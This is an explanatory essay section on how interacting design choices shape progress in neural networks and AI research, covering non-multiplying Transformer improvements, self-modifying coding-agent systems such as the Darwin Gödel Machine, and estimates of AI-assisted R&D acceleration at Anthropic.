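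The weights of a network interact strongly. In the toy network, raising the weight a increases the output if b is positive and reduces it if b is negative. The effect of raising b depends on the sign of a in the same way, so this is reciprocal sign epistasis. In a large network, the effect of one weight can depend on most of the others.

Training can handle these interactions partly because its steps can be very small. Suppose a and b are both 0.5, so ab is 0.25. Raising either by 0.1 adds 0.05, but raising both adds 0.11, so the interaction contributes 0.01. If the steps are 0.01 instead, each separate effect is 0.005, which is ten times smaller, but the interaction is 0.0001, which is a hundred times smaller. Over a short enough step, any smooth landscape therefore behaves almost as if K = 0. Interactions between loci with two states can't be reduced this way, because each locus can only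 switch from one state to the other.

A landscape with low K can still have traps, as the example of 50 separate pairs shows. The success of gradient descent is therefore not evidence that a network has low K, and we can learn little from it about the search through designs.

### Do separate improvements multiply?

Gundlach and colleagues measured how much computing each design change saves. A change has a gain of 2 if the network can reach the same loss with half the computing. If two changes with gains of 2 and 3 do not interact, their combined gain should be 6.

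Researchers took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights and replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. They also retuned the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps.

| Modern choice | Gain over the alternative |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a rule for how units respond to their inputs | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding, a way of marking word order | 1.44 |
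| Rescaling signals before each block of layers instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A simpler formula for that rescaling | 1.09 |
| A different schedule for reducing the learning rate | Less than 1.05 |

They then reversed all these choices at once. The separate gains implied that the modern network would be 3.55 times as efficient as this older version, but the measured figure was 1.33. When they also included the change from the LSTM, an earlier design that processes text one piece at a time, the separate gains implied a combined gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times.

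The size of the shortfall depends on the method. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to networks of many sizes. Comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55. In the comparison with the LSTM, however, individual runs give 5.9, which makes the shortfall larger. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the improvements interact than of how strongly they interact.

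This may be because the components depend on each other, rather than because of diminishing returns. Suppose two new components double efficiency when used together and do nothing separately. Removing either from the finished system halves its efficiency, so each appears to have a gain of 2, and the product is 4 instead of the true 2. Adding either alone to the old system has no effect, so each appears to have a gain of 1, and the product is 1. Gundlach and colleagues removed components from a modern system, and they offer a similar explanation, noting that a Model T engine might work worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T.

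Developers usually start from the old system, so they could reject a useful component because it depends on another that does not exist yet. Some choices may even reverse each other's effects. Adam, on which AdamW is based, works better than simple gradient descent for Transformers, yet Gundlach and colleagues note that most of the best LSTMs used simple gradient descent or another method. This suggests sign epistasis between architecture and training method, though past developers' preferences are not a controlled test.

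Retuning can also hide or reveal an advantage. Researchers long considered simple gradient descent inherently worse for Transformers, but a 2025 study found only a very small gap with the right settings. A developer who switched methods without retuning would have missed this.

None of the replacements clearly improved the modern Transformer, so it was a local peak among the tested alternatives. The experiments don't show whether the older Transformer was a lower peak or whether developers could have improved it one change at a time. Treating the two rescaling changes as one leaves four changes, which allow 16 combinations. Testing all 16 would show which changes reverse each other's effects and provide enough data to calculate γ, the correlation of fitness effects that Ghafari and colleagues use to measure epistasis.

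### Gains that depend on scale

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also depends on the amount of computing available. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower level, which takes more computing to reach. In their fitted curves, the advantage grows by a factor of about 1.9 with each tenfold increase in computing. They estimate that, at the scale of 2023 models, replacing an LSTM with an early Transformer reduces the computing needed by a factor of 352.

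Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the design changes they considered gave a combined 3,360-fold gain by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from the Transformer and from a better rule for dividing computing between network size and training data. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, attribute algorithmic progress mostly to many small changes. The Gundlach estimate extrapolates two curves from small networks to about a million times as much computing. Changing the difference between the curves' slopes by 25% gives totals from 485 to 35,860.

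Measured progress can also depend heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same modern design. Their efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year over LSTMs but stays at a factor of 2 over slightly simpler Transformers. Because the design never changes, the apparent yearly progress comes entirely from more computing.

A design could be worse at small scale and better at large scale. The fitted curves for the Transformer and the LSTM cross at roughly 10^13 arithmetic operations, about a thousandth of the smallest amount of computation used to fit them. If the curves held at that scale and below, the LSTM would be better below the crossing point. A developer who tested new designs only on very small networks might then reject one that would perform better at full size.

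*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case of this dependence:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further to 20 adds nothing until the developer also has more computing. Better algorithms never reduce capability in this model, so there is no sign epistasis, but a developer who improves only the algorithms eventually reaches level ground. The paper also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because developers were expanding their computing at the time. With a fixed amount of computing, they might have found different improvements.

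### A program that rewrites its own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) automated part of the search through designs. They named their system after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change helps. Their system tests each change instead.

It works on coding agents, programs that let a language model read, edit and run code. The language model's weights stay fixed while the code around it changes. The system repeats four steps:

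1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but even low-scoring agents have a chance.
2. A language model studies one of the parent's failures and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to produce a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

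Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real software problems, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. They also tested three altered versions of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest-scoring agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
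| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive gained almost nothing, but this does not show that it was stuck on a local peak. It always continued from the newest agent that could still edit code, even if that agent was worse than its parent, so it drifted. An adaptive walk would have rejected harmful changes.

The version that always picked the best agent is closer to a hill climber. The full system scored higher, which suggests that some good designs are easier to reach through worse ones. The ancestry of its best SWE-bench agent also included two drops in score, as one would expect from a search that crosses a valley between peaks.

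Chance could explain part of this evidence. An agent that solves about half of 200 tasks has a random error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a small drop in score may not be a real valley. On Polyglot, the gap between 38% and 30% is four tasks out of 50. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Measuring how much of the gap was luck would require similar repeats of the version that always picked the best agent.

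The full version scored 11 points higher on SWE-bench than the version where the starting agent made every change, which suggests that better coding agents are also better at improving agents. Both versions used an archive, so this comparison tests how well the agent makes improvements, not whether an archive helps the search escape local peaks. The full run also cost more, at about $22,000 compared with about $10,000.

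### The same software with different models

Zhang and colleagues also moved the improved software to other language models. The SWE-bench search in the table used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the agents in the Polyglot search solved the tasks with o3-mini.

| Benchmark | Language model | Starting software | Improved software |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
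| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The best Polyglot agent scores 30.7% here, down from 38% in the search, because this test used the full benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over to other models. The improved software scored higher in every case, so these results show no sign epistasis. But the gain ranges from about 1 to 40 percentage points, so the value of the software depends heavily on the model. The Polyglot software may mainly correct weaknesses that o3-mini has and the Claude models do not.

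These tests compare complete packages of software changes. They do not show whether the individual changes within a package reverse each other's effects.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a newer system called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues published in 2026. The name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. The system chooses what to modify next by rating each agent on how well its clade performs, so a mediocre agent can rank highly if it leads to good ones.

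On the three-locus landscape near the start, a greedy walk from 100 gets stuck at 000, although the less fit neighbour 101 leads to the global peak. A search that rated 000 and 101 by their descendants would prefer 101. But it would first have to explore some of those descendants, and with coding agents, testing each one takes time and money.

### Why faster progress does not reveal K

AI systems now help to improve their successors. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines how much this speeds up progress at the company. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

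The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a speed-up of 1.9 on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

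METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this overlooks the computing used for experiments, which a company has good reason to expand when AI makes its researchers more productive. Tadepalli uses a model in which

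rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental computing^0.45.

In this model, doubling the effective amount of labour speeds up progress by 46%. Doubling experimental computing as well raises the total speed-up to 100%. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once growth in experimental computing is included. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish also said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

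The pace of progress cannot show how strongly design choices interact, because the same speed-up could have either of two causes. A company may be trying more changes, thanks to more staff, computing or AI assistance, or each change may be more likely to help because interactions are weaker.

Suppose that, in McNerney and colleagues' model, a company doubles its total number of attempts every year and each attempt redraws two components. If the difficulty of improving a single component, γ, is 1, performance grows by a factor of √2 a year, doubling every two years. The company could make performance double every year either by quadrupling its total attempts each year or by continuing to double them and redesigning the system so that each attempt redraws only one component. Both changes would produce the same performance record, although only the redesign weakens interactions.

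A record of failed attempts could distinguish these cases. In the model, the share of attempts that succeed falls each year to a quarter of its previous value in the first case and to half in the second. A company's researchers could look for such a pattern, but outsiders have less evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could help other developers move faster.
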